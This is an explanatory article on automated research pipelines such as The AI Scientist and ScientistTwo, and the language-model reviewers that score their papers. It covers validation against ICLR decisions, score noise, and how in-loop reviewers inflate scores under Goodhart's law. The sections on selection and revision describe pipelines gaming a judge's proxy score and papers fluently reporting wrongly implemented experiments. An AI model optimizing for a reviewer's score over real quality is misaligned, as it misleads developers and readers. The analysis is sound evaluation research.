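# Automated research pipelines scored by language-model reviewers

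## What these systems are and why a reviewer's score matters

An automated research pipeline is a computer system that takes a research topic and returns a finished scientific paper, with little or no human work. It combines many calls to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with ordinary software that runs code, searches databases and typesets documents. Most pipelines do research on machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory. At the end, many have an LLM act as a peer reviewer, which reads the finished paper and returns a written review and a score. A model in this role is called an LLM reviewer, or judge. Developers quote its scores as evidence of how good their systems are. Some also use the scores to decide which papers the system keeps, what it revises and how they train it.

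### One paper, from idea to review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a pipeline that the company Sakana AI built with university partners. If a researcher gave it the topic "training small language models" and left it to run, the work would go roughly as follows.

First, a language model proposes an idea, for example that dropout works better if its strength increases as training goes on. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not simply memorise its data.) The model writes down a title, a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. An ordinary program then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, and the pipeline drops the idea if the search finds something too similar.

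Another model call writes the code, a Python script that trains one network with rising dropout and one with constant dropout. The Python interpreter runs it. If the script crashes, the pipeline sends the error message to a model, which tries to fix the code. In the variant that starts from a human-written code template, the model gets up to four repair attempts per experiment, and a timer stops any run after two hours. A completed run saves its numerical results to files, and more model-written code plots them.

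A model also writes the manuscript. It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots, then searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, to find papers to cite. A typesetting program compiles the text into a PDF and sends back any errors. Finally, the LLM reviewer receives the paper and a conference's reviewer guidelines, and returns lists of strengths and weaknesses, a set of scores, and a decision to accept or reject.

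The ordinary programs in this chain catch crashes, missing files and documents that will not compile. They cannot check whether the script raises the dropout, whether both networks trained for equally long, or whether a gain of half a percentage point is more than luck. Those checks require judgement, and in an unattended run only another model call can supply it. Yamada and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures, so mistakes of this kind get through.

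Artifacts are everything the run produces besides the PDF (code, logs, data, result files). For the dropout paper, the most informative artifact would be the training log, since it shows whether the accuracy in the results table came from an actual run. In manuscript-only review the reviewer sees only the PDF, while artifact-aware review also gives the reviewer access to artifacts such as the log.

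### How conferences score a paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and LLM reviewers use review forms copied from those conferences. The conferences that come up most often are NeurIPS and ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. ICLR posts its reviews and decisions online, including those for rejected papers, so automatic reviewers are usually tested on ICLR papers.

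An ICLR paper typically gets three to five reviewers, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). Each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, then gives an overall rating and sub-scores for soundness (whether the methods and evidence hold up), presentation (whether the paper is clearly written) and contribution (whether it adds anything). The overall rating is roughly a mark out of ten, but ICLR allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025 and changed to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026, so averages from before and after the change are not exactly comparable. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used the 2026 form to grade machine-written papers, gives the range of the sub-scores as 1 to 4 and the acceptance threshold as an overall 6.

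That threshold doesn't strictly determine acceptance. Authors reply to their reviews in a rebuttal, reviewers may then change their scores, and a senior reviewer, the area chair, considers the whole file. The average final score for ICLR 2025 submissions was 5.15. Papers whose scores rose during the rebuttal had a final average of 5.97, and Kargaran and colleagues found that only 55.7% of them were accepted, which suggests that an average near 6 is closer to borderline than to a pass. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Tang and colleagues cite this figure when they assess their own reviewers' disagreements.

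People say a paper has "passed peer review" whether it was accepted by a main conference or by a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference and often with a narrow theme. Workshops are much easier to get into. ICLR's main conference accepted 31% of submissions in 2024, 32% in 2025 and, by the count in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, about 27% in 2026. The ICLR 2025 workshop to which Sakana AI sent its papers accepted 70%.

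### Why developers want an automatic reviewer

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the cost of a generated paper below $15 and the possible output at hundreds of papers a week. No research group can read that much. FARS, a pipeline from the company Analemma, later wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. Tang and colleagues asked for volunteers to review them. Of the 583 people who applied, the team chose 88, and 55 of those delivered at least one review. After three weeks there were 282 valid reviews, and 26 of the papers had none.

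Human reviewers were already in short supply. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 meeting and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. The AAAI, which runs another large AI conference, used a system based on GPT-5 to add one review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the system finished in under a day.

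Developers use LLM reviewers partly because of the volume of papers, and partly because research quality has no simple measure like a chess program's wins and losses or the share of test pictures an image classifier gets right. A developer who switches to a newer language model needs some number to tell whether the papers improved, and the conference rating is readily available. Yamada and colleagues used their LLM reviewer to compare underlying models and computing budgets.

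### The score as a stand-in

A review score used like this is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) use the word "proxy" in *The Agentic Scientist* for the AI review scores of their papers. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that link tends to weaken once people select for the proxy or reward it. For example, a call centre that pays its staff per call gets more calls but solves fewer problems.

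One simple way to select for a review score is best-of-n selection, in which a developer produces n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a developer might generate twenty versions of the dropout paper and keep only the top-scoring one. This favors whatever raises the score, even if nobody trains a model or intends to fool the judge.

Where the reviewer sits in the process matters a lot. An in-loop reviewer is one whose scores or comments the pipeline uses while it produces, selects or learns to write papers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system of the same name in which a poor simulated review sends the draft back for more experiments. A held-out reviewer plays no part in the pipeline and only measures the result. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three LLMs grade 75 finished papers from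 five systems. But a held-out reviewer is not necessarily independent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that reviewer models usually come from the same model family as the writer. A held-out reviewer from that family may well share the writer's blind spots.

### Three readings of one number

A 6 for the dropout paper could mean that its claims are true, which would require that rising dropout did beat constant dropout, and for the reason given. It could also mean that the work matters because reading it would change how somebody trains networks, or that conference reviewers would probably accept it. A paper can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A correct experiment can establish something nobody needed to know. A paper can also be accepted on the strength of a wrong number that its reviewers had no reason to check, since ICLR tells its 2026 reviewers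 that they need not read the supplementary material.

The same ICLR guide asks reviewers separately whether the paper supports its claims and how significant the work is. The overall rating combines these two judgments. In the volunteer reviews of FARS papers, it correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74), then with soundness (0.65) and least with presentation (0.45). A reader cannot work out any of these three scores from the overall rating alone.

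Developers have tested only one of the three readings, acceptance. Yamada and colleagues validated their reviewer by comparing its verdicts with past ICLR decisions, and a good match supports the claim that the model can predict the outcomes of ordinary conference submissions. In its announcement of the work, Sakana AI goes further and concludes from rising scores that better underlying models produce better papers. That may well be true, but the match with ICLR decisions does not establish it, because acceptance is not the same as quality and generated papers may have flaws that are rare in papers from research groups.

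A language model won't automatically be good even at predicting acceptance. Verma gave six OpenAI models a conference's reviewer guidelines and 137 papers from its 2017 meeting. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Stronger models exist now, but the result is a good reason not to take a model's raw verdict at face value.

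### From 2024 to late 2026

Lu and colleagues posted the first AI Scientist preprint in August 2024. Their system included an LLM reviewer, and they proposed feeding its reviews back into later ideas. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) followed in April 2025, along with a manuscript that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and *Nature* published an account of the whole project in 2026. Other groups were meanwhile building review into the production of papers. CycleResearcher's developers, for example, trained its writing model with a paired reviewer model's scores as the reward. In spring 2026, volunteers reviewed the output of FARS, the first of these systems to publish its papers in bulk, including weak ones. ScientistTwo came in September and Sakana AI's Agentic Scientist in October. In November, Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) described an experiment in which 35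 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote studies and reviewed one another's for twelve weeks.

The effect of scoring on research depends on what earns a high score. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. Authors choose between research aimed at acceptance and exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and judging by superficial signals of merit. If y is the share of reviews that are superficial, an author's advantage from aiming at acceptance is α + βy. Liu and colleagues worry about the case where α is negative, so exploration is the better choice when all reviews are careful, but β is positive and large enough that aiming at acceptance becomes the better choice once y passes −α/β. For example, if α = −2 and β = 5, the switch happens when 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers face a similar tradeoff,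 because careful reading becomes more burdensome when many papers are aimed at acceptance. A research community can therefore settle into either exploratory research with careful review or acceptance-driven research with superficial review, and stay there.

Liu and colleagues do not claim to forecast any actual conference, and their numerical inputs are illustrative. Still, a pipeline that takes its scores from one LLM reviewer looks like an extreme case of their model. It faces no mixture of careful and careless reviewers, so y is in effect 0 or 1, depending on how the LLM judges. What a pipeline produces when its developers select both it and its papers for the score remains an empirical question.

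## How a language-model reviewer turns a paper into a score

The Automated Reviewer scores the finished papers of The AI Scientist. Yamada and colleagues built it on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and published its prompts, code and error rates, so a reader can trace the whole process from paper to score.

### From PDF to decision

An ordinary program first extracts the raw text of the PDF, so the reviewer receives the captions and any discussion of the plots, but not the plots themselves. Yamada and colleagues tried adding a model that can read images, but the results did not improve.

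The text then goes into a prompt that tells the model to act as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine learning venue and includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model must answer in a fixed format that software can read, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. It also gives marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level and a preliminary verdict. The model writes the overall score as it writes the rest of the review, without using a formula to derive it from the other marks.

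The pipeline does this five times with the same model and the same prompt. The five reviews differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A sixth call then gives o4-mini the role of area chair, with instructions to be critical and cautious, find consensus and respect all the reviewers' opinions. The model merges the five reviews into one, whose verdict is the final decision. The published prompt for this step contains the reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the area chair cannot check disputed points against it.

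The reviewer does not search the literature, so it has to judge whether an idea is new from what o4-mini learned in training. It also sees no code or experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues left the logs out deliberately to make a fair comparison with human reviewers, who usually judge only the final paper, but they suggest that logs could enrich later versions.

### How much five reviews add

Merging five reviews was the only addition Yamada and colleagues tried that improved every measure. For example, the share of accepted papers that the reviewer wrongly rejected fell from 15% to 9%.

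Reviews sampled from one model have correlated errors, so averaging five of them improves accuracy less than averaging five independent reviews would. If n reviews have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviews. With an illustrative r of 0.4, the average of five reviews is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Adding more reviews can't raise the equivalent number of independent reviews above 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

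Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight LLMs from different model families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But a panel of eight did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The LLMs' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and even as a group they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Mueller tried six remedies, such as more diverse models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the scores. The Automated Reviewer uses the same model for all five of its reviews, so they probably share even more of their errors.

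### Reviewers that search or specialise

Some newer reviewers do search the literature. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides the work among several agents, each a model call with its own task. One agent summarises the paper's main claims, method and evidence. Another searches for related work from before the submission date, and a "historian" turns the results into a short chronology of the field. A "baseline scout" looks for competing methods that the paper should have compared with its own. Further agents ask and answer sceptical questions about novelty and technical soundness, and a final agent writes the review. Each review costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes.

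For the dropout paper, the baseline scout might find an earlier dropout schedule that the experiment left out, while the Automated Reviewer could do so only from memory. But ScholarPeer still does manuscript-only review. Its soundness agents compare the paper's claims with its own account of its methods and results, so they could not discover that the script never raised the dropout.

DeepReviewer relies on training more than on a chain of agents. Its developers fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further on reviews. The larger version has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *DeepReview* (2025) reports that it made the right accept-or-reject decision for 64% of ICLR 2024 papers. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It picked the better of two papers 62% of the time, compared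 with 50% for random guessing.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is available only through a website, and its code is not public. Goyal and colleagues tested it on 50 papers. A language model compared the reviews and rated ScholarPeer's better for 54% of the papers and Stanford's better for 46%, which is practically a tie in such a small sample. The same model rated ScholarPeer better than the larger DeepReviewer in about 90% of comparisons. These results reflect one model's judgments of the reviews and don't measure which system's scores are more accurate.

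### Agreement with conference decisions

To validate the Automated Reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and another set from 2025 that could not have been in o4-mini's training data. Their human benchmark came from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. They treated one committee's decision as the correct answer and the other's as a prediction.

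A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two rates, so a reviewer that guesses at random gets about 0.5.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
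| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of papers accepted in the sample | 27% | 35% | 44% |

The Automated Reviewer matches a human committee on balanced accuracy, but this measure depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and accepted about one in six of those the other committee had rejected. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer rejected about one in six of the accepted papers and accepted about half of the rejected ones. An author with a good paper might well prefer the Automated Reviewer, but someone who needs to filter hundreds of machine-written papers should prefer the humans.

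The Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers, but most of the gap seems to come from the different samples of papers on which they were tested. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of acceptable papers that it finds. It tends to be higher when a sample contains more acceptable papers, and the 2025 sample contained far more than the NeurIPS one. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would get an F1 of 0.61, well above the human 0.49. If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on the NeurIPS mix of papers, its F1 would be about 0.51. Yamada and colleagues present the higher F1 as a sign that the Automated Reviewer does better than humans, although they acknowledge that the difference between the samples could explain it.

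Yamada and colleagues could hardly have avoided the mismatch. They say that ICLR is the only main machine learning conference that releases all its decisions, and that NeurIPS 2021 ran the only modern experiment with duplicate committees. How well a second human committee would have predicted the ICLR decisions is therefore unknown, so "on par with human reviewers" is a less exact claim than it sounds.

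The reviewer's leniency depends partly on the wording of its prompt. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject if uncertain, the false positive rate of a single review fell from 0.45 to 0.18, and the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. This pattern of errors is close to that of human reviewers, and balanced accuracy barely changed. When they told the model to accept if uncertain, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. They kept the neutral wording because neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement. The choice of model mattered just as much. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o accepted 3% of the rejected papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74%. An "accept" from such a reviewer therefore can't be interpreted until someone has measured its error rates with that model and prompt.

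Memory could also inflate the results, because a model may have read about a paper's acceptance during training. Balanced accuracy fell slightly on the 2025 papers, though the drop is within the margin of error. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tests newer models for such memory directly by asking each one, in a fresh session, whether it recognises a paper's title and whether any venue accepted the paper.

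### When acceptable papers are rare

At least a third of the papers in each ICLR sample were good enough for the conference. A pipeline's papers may be much weaker, in which case false positives matter far more.

Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 papers and a human committee would accept 100 of them, though those 100 are not necessarily correct. With its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer accepts 83 of the 100. It also accepts 52% of the other 900, or 468 papers, so the committee would accept only about 15% of the 551 papers it accepts. A reviewer with the human error rates accepts 48 of the 100 and 153 of the others, which raises that share to about 24%, but it rejects more than half of the papers the committee would accept.

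Neither figure is impressive, since picking papers at random would give 10%. The "reject if uncertain" prompt would reach about 27% if its error rates carried over, so a developer could get a stricter filter from the same model by changing the prompt. But all of these numbers depend on the error rates staying the same for papers from a pipeline, which nobody has shown.

An LLM reviewer can be strict and still miss a methodological or statistical flaw in a paper. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one such flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and had four LLMs review them. The best model detected 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17%, although about three quarters of the models' reviews of the original articles recommended major revision or rejection. These were journal articles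 from other fields, so the rates may not carry over to machine learning papers.

### Scoring the same paper again

A paper's score also depends on chance. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had several LLMs review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third.

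Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Human reviewers often disagree by more than that, so Voss seems too harsh in regarding even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper as a basic failure. Such a change matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold, or when a developer compares several drafts of similar quality.

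Averaging several reviews reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't correct a reviewer that is consistently too generous, because the average of inflated scores is still inflated. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini rated about 230 papers from their abstracts. When every rating of 6 or more counted as an acceptance, the model's agreement with the real decisions, corrected for chance, was almost zero (a kappa of 0.046, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Averaging repeated ratings never raised kappa above 0.052. Moving the threshold so that the model rejected as many papers as the humans had raised it to 0.29 with a single rating. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, and it saw only abstracts, so these values are weak evidence about current reviewers, but averaging would not correct consistent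 generosity in those reviewers either.

Replacing the model can change the scores much more than repeating the review. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six LLM reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while Haiku and Sonnet did so for 7% and 17%. None of the six came close to ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. Different thresholds would not fully solve the problem, because the models also ranked the papers differently. The rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The results for o4-mini therefore do not transfer to other judges, and a developer who switches to a different judge, or even to a new version of the same one, has to validate it again.

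### Reviews as advice

The written comments may be more useful than the score. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), King and Worthington compare AI reviews with unusually high-quality human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The study covers all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. The papers ranged from statistical analyses and mathematical models to purely qualitative work.

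Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human experts and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was which. The AI reviews scored much higher than the human reviews on every measure King and Worthington constructed. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, GPT-5.5 and the former editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

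This is strong evidence that a good LLM can give authors useful comments. One language model might simply prefer another's style, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. More importantly for automated pipelines, rapidPeer's reviewers are told not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. The experiment evaluated the quality of advice, so it doesn't show whether a model's score of 6 or its "accept" is right.

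Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. When Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had expert scientists judge reviews point by point, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. Public review tools also vary widely in precision, the share of their criticisms that are valid. On CMU's benchmark of 78 papers, the Stanford reviewer's precision was 59.8%, while CMU's own tool reached 95.5% but raised fewer than half as many points per paper.

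The AAAI's 2026 trial, which added a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, is the largest deployment to date, according to King and Worthington. The conference had received nearly 29,000 submissions, and Verma puts its programme committee at 28,000 people. The trial showed that a conference can produce and use that many AI reviews. But human reviewers also assessed every paper, so the trial did not test what would happen if an LLM's score alone decided the outcome.

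### The papers behind the validation

The Automated Reviewer's error rates come from ordinary ICLR submissions, which people researched and wrote for human readers. They could not have revised their drafts to suit this reviewer, because o4-mini did not exist when they submitted them. For such papers, the validation supports the modest claim that the reviewer agrees with the conference well above chance and is much more lenient than a human committee.

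A judge's error rate depends partly on the papers it scores. When people do the research, clear writing and thorough experiments often accompany competent work because the same people are responsible for both, so a judge that relies heavily on the writing can still predict many decisions correctly. A language model can write a fluent paper about an experiment it implemented incorrectly, so the writing in a pipeline's output is weaker evidence of competent work.

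Selection makes this worse, because a pipeline that keeps the drafts its reviewer rates highest is more likely to keep drafts the reviewer overrates. The false positive rate of 0.52 comes from papers not selected this way. The rate could be considerably higher for papers that a pipeline has chosen or revised to score well with its reviewer.

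## How the score steers the pipeline

The harm a reviewer's errors do depends on how the developer uses the score. An inflated final grade misleads whoever reads it, but an inflated score used inside the pipeline can change which papers the pipeline produces and what they say.

### Five uses of a score

In order of increasing pressure, developers use review scores for:

1. Measuring finished papers. If the reviewer overrates fluent prose, the developer gets a misleading number, but the papers stay as they were.
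2. Comparing system designs. A developer who scores two versions of a pipeline and keeps the better one lets the reviewer's preferences into the design, though only through a few decisions.
3. Choosing among candidates. The score decides which papers anyone gets to read.
4. Revising until the reviewer is satisfied. The reviewer's comments tell the writing model what to change, so the pipeline no longer has to wait for a draft that happens to score well.
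5. Training the writer on the reviewer's preferences. Thousands of comparisons adjust the writing model itself, which affects every paper it writes afterwards.

The uses are ordered by how deeply the reviewer's preferences influence the work. Deeper influence doesn't necessarily raise the score more, since picking the best of many candidates can raise it more than light training does. The table shows which of these uses apply to each of four reviewers in three systems.

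| Reviewer and system | Measures papers | Compares designs | Chooses candidates | Guides revision | Trains the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, The AI Scientist | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Stanford reviewer, ScientistTwo | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ScholarPeer, ScientistTwo | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| CycleReviewer, CycleResearcher | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

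### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist makes many judgements before the Automated Reviewer runs. It first builds an archive of ideas by repeatedly giving a model the ideas so far and prompting it for another. The same model rates each idea it proposes from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. A literature check of up to ten rounds follows.

The version that starts from a human-written code template plans up to five experiments per idea and runs them in order. The template-free version writes its own code and explores many variants in a tree search. Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its script, plan, results and plots, and a child node repairs or improves its parent. The search has four stages:

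1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic version of the code runs.
2. Tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate.
3. The main research agenda, which runs until the computing budget for the stage is spent.
4. Ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes, also until the budget is spent.

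The published accounts differ on when stage 2 ends. In the main article, Yamada and colleagues require stable training curves and successful runs on at least two datasets. In the supplement, they require the code to beat a baseline on metrics that a language model chose right after generating the idea.

For a stage 3 node of the dropout paper, Claude Sonnet 4 might write a plan and a script that raises dropout linearly during training. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results and shows the plots to GPT-4o. The system also marks the node as buggy if a plot has an unlabelled axis or a missing legend. It then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node to repair, and otherwise GPT-4o guides the choice based on performance, training behaviour and plot quality. At the end of each stage,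 a language model selects the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage.

A model summarizes the experimental records, and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes a manuscript from the summary. The reasoning model then revises the text several times, using GPT-4o to compare each figure with its caption and a program to check the formatting.

Language models choose among candidates throughout the search, and a plot's appearance can affect which experiments continue. But none of these choices depends on a review score. The Automated Reviewer grades papers after the pipeline has finished them, and Yamada and colleagues use its grades to compare configurations.

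The team chose the papers for a conference workshop by hand, filtering the most promising outputs at each stage until it had three manuscripts. It checked whether the idea fitted the workshop's theme, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Checking the implementation required someone to read the code, which the Automated Reviewer never receives.

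### What the rising scores show

Yamada and colleagues ran the pipeline with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and the Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from more recently released models. Release date accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.00001), although each point averages only three or six papers. They also gave the template-free version a larger search budget, and its average score rose from about 3.2 to about 4.0 as the number of experimental nodes approached 30.

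The Automated Reviewer was not used to produce these papers, so the pipeline could not have tailored them to it. But its scores can still be biased towards one group of papers. Suppose a paper's score is Q + B plus random noise, where Q is the score a perfect reviewer would give and B is the reviewer's bias towards that paper. Over enough papers the noise averages out, and the difference between two designs' average scores is ΔQ + ΔB. Bias distorts the comparison only if its average differs between the designs. If the reviewer scores every paper one point too high, ΔB is zero and the comparison is unaffected.

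Newer models are better at programming and planning experiments, which should raise Q, but they also write more polished text. If the reviewer rewards polish for its own sake, B rises too, and the curve cannot show how much of the increase comes from each. At least some of the improvement is probably real, given how much the models' coding has improved, but the slope could considerably overstate how much the research has improved.

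The search curve is less exposed to this problem if the same models write the papers at every budget. But a larger search gives GPT-4o more runs to choose from, and it chooses partly on performance. If thirty runs test equally good methods, the luckiest of the thirty will still look better than the luckiest of five. The AI Scientist can partly correct for this by repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting the average and spread. A reviewer that reads only the manuscript still cannot tell how many other runs the search discarded.

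### ScientistTwo

ScientistTwo, the Google system from September 2026, takes a published paper and tries to beat its method. It looks for limitations in the paper, proposes ideas to overcome them, tests the ideas and writes up the best one. Each paper it writes takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average, mostly because the system runs so many experiments.

Nam and colleagues describe every stage with the same loop, in which one agent produces something and a critic decides its fate. In simplified form:

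```
for each round, up to the limit:
    decision, comments = critic(work)
    if decision is ACCEPT: pass work to the next stage
    if decision is REFINE: work = improve(work, comments)
    if decision is DISCARD: stop and drop the work
if the rounds run out: drop the work
```

The loop selects for different things depending on what the critic checks. In the experimental stages, the critic checks whether a new method beats the old one, first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. After the ablation studies, another critic examines where the gain came from. In one case, a new method for medical time series beat the original on five of six metrics, but the critic traced the gain to generic training tricks and rejected the method as a contribution, even though the results could have made an impressive paper.

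Once there is a manuscript, the critic is ScholarPeer, Google's multi-agent reviewer, and the paper needs a score of at least 8 out of 10 to pass. If it scores lower, a planning agent turns the review into a list of further experiments, a coding agent runs them, and another agent adds the results to the paper and revises its claims. ScholarPeer then scores the new version. This cycle runs at most twice, and a paper still below 8 moves on anyway, which is more lenient than the general loop.

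Finally, a meta-review agent reads the manuscript together with ScholarPeer's review and checks whether the paper meets the standard of a top conference. If it doesn't, the system reworks the underlying method once. It keeps the new method only if another agent rates its results higher than the old ones. ScholarPeer's review can therefore affect both the text and the research.

Nam and colleagues tried ScientistTwo on 107 problems, each from a paper accepted at one of the three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 or ICML 2026). It improved on the published method in 86 cases, or 80.4%. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a minority of very large gains pulls the average up. A language model extracted these gains from the papers' main results tables.

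ScholarPeer gave ScientistTwo's 86 papers an average score of 7.5 and accepted 91.9% of them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave them an average of 5.7 and accepted 72.1%. It accepted no papers from the earlier systems in the comparison. ScientistTwo's acceptance rates exclude the 21 problems on which it failed. With those included, ScholarPeer accepted papers from about 74% of the 107 attempts, and the Stanford reviewer from about 58%.

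### Two judges of the same papers

ScholarPeer is both the in-loop reviewer and one of the two final judges. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this by calling its scores an "in-distribution" evaluation. Two of ScholarPeer's developers also worked on ScientistTwo. The Stanford reviewer is held out, since neither ScientistTwo nor the systems it was compared with used it during development.

The loop's effect is visible in the 49 papers that started from ICML 2026 spotlight papers, which are accepted papers that the conference singles out. Nam and colleagues had both reviewers score these 49 papers before and after revision, and also score all 64 human-written spotlight papers.

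| Papers | ScholarPeer, in the loop | Stanford reviewer, held out |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 (46.9% accepted) | 5.6 (49.0%) |
| ScientistTwo, one review round | 6.9 (79.6%) | 5.8 (73.5%) |
| ScientistTwo, up to two rounds | 7.6 (93.9%) | 5.7 (69.4%) |
| Human-written spotlight papers | 6.9 (79.7%) | 6.1 (96.9%) |

Over the two rounds, ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points and the Stanford reviewer's by 0.1. Nam and colleagues emphasise that the Stanford acceptance rate also rose, by about 24 percentage points in the first round. Many drafts were evidently so close to the Stanford reviewer's threshold that a small improvement was enough for them to pass. In the second round, ScholarPeer's average rose by another 0.7 points, while the Stanford reviewer's did not rise.

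ScholarPeer rates ScientistTwo's final papers above the human-written spotlight papers, but the Stanford reviewer rates them below. ScholarPeer's scores are probably somewhat inflated even if the writing agent never learns what raises them, because a paper that gets an 8 by luck leaves the loop with that score, while one that gets a 6 by bad luck is scored again.

The results of a small human evaluation are closer to the held-out reviewer's scores than to ScholarPeer's. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 ScientistTwo papers with the human-written NeurIPS papers they were based on. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, they gave ScientistTwo 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. The Stanford reviewer also rated the two groups about equal, giving the NeurIPS-based papers 5.6 and their human counterparts 5.5. ScholarPeer gave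 them 7.3 and 6.2.

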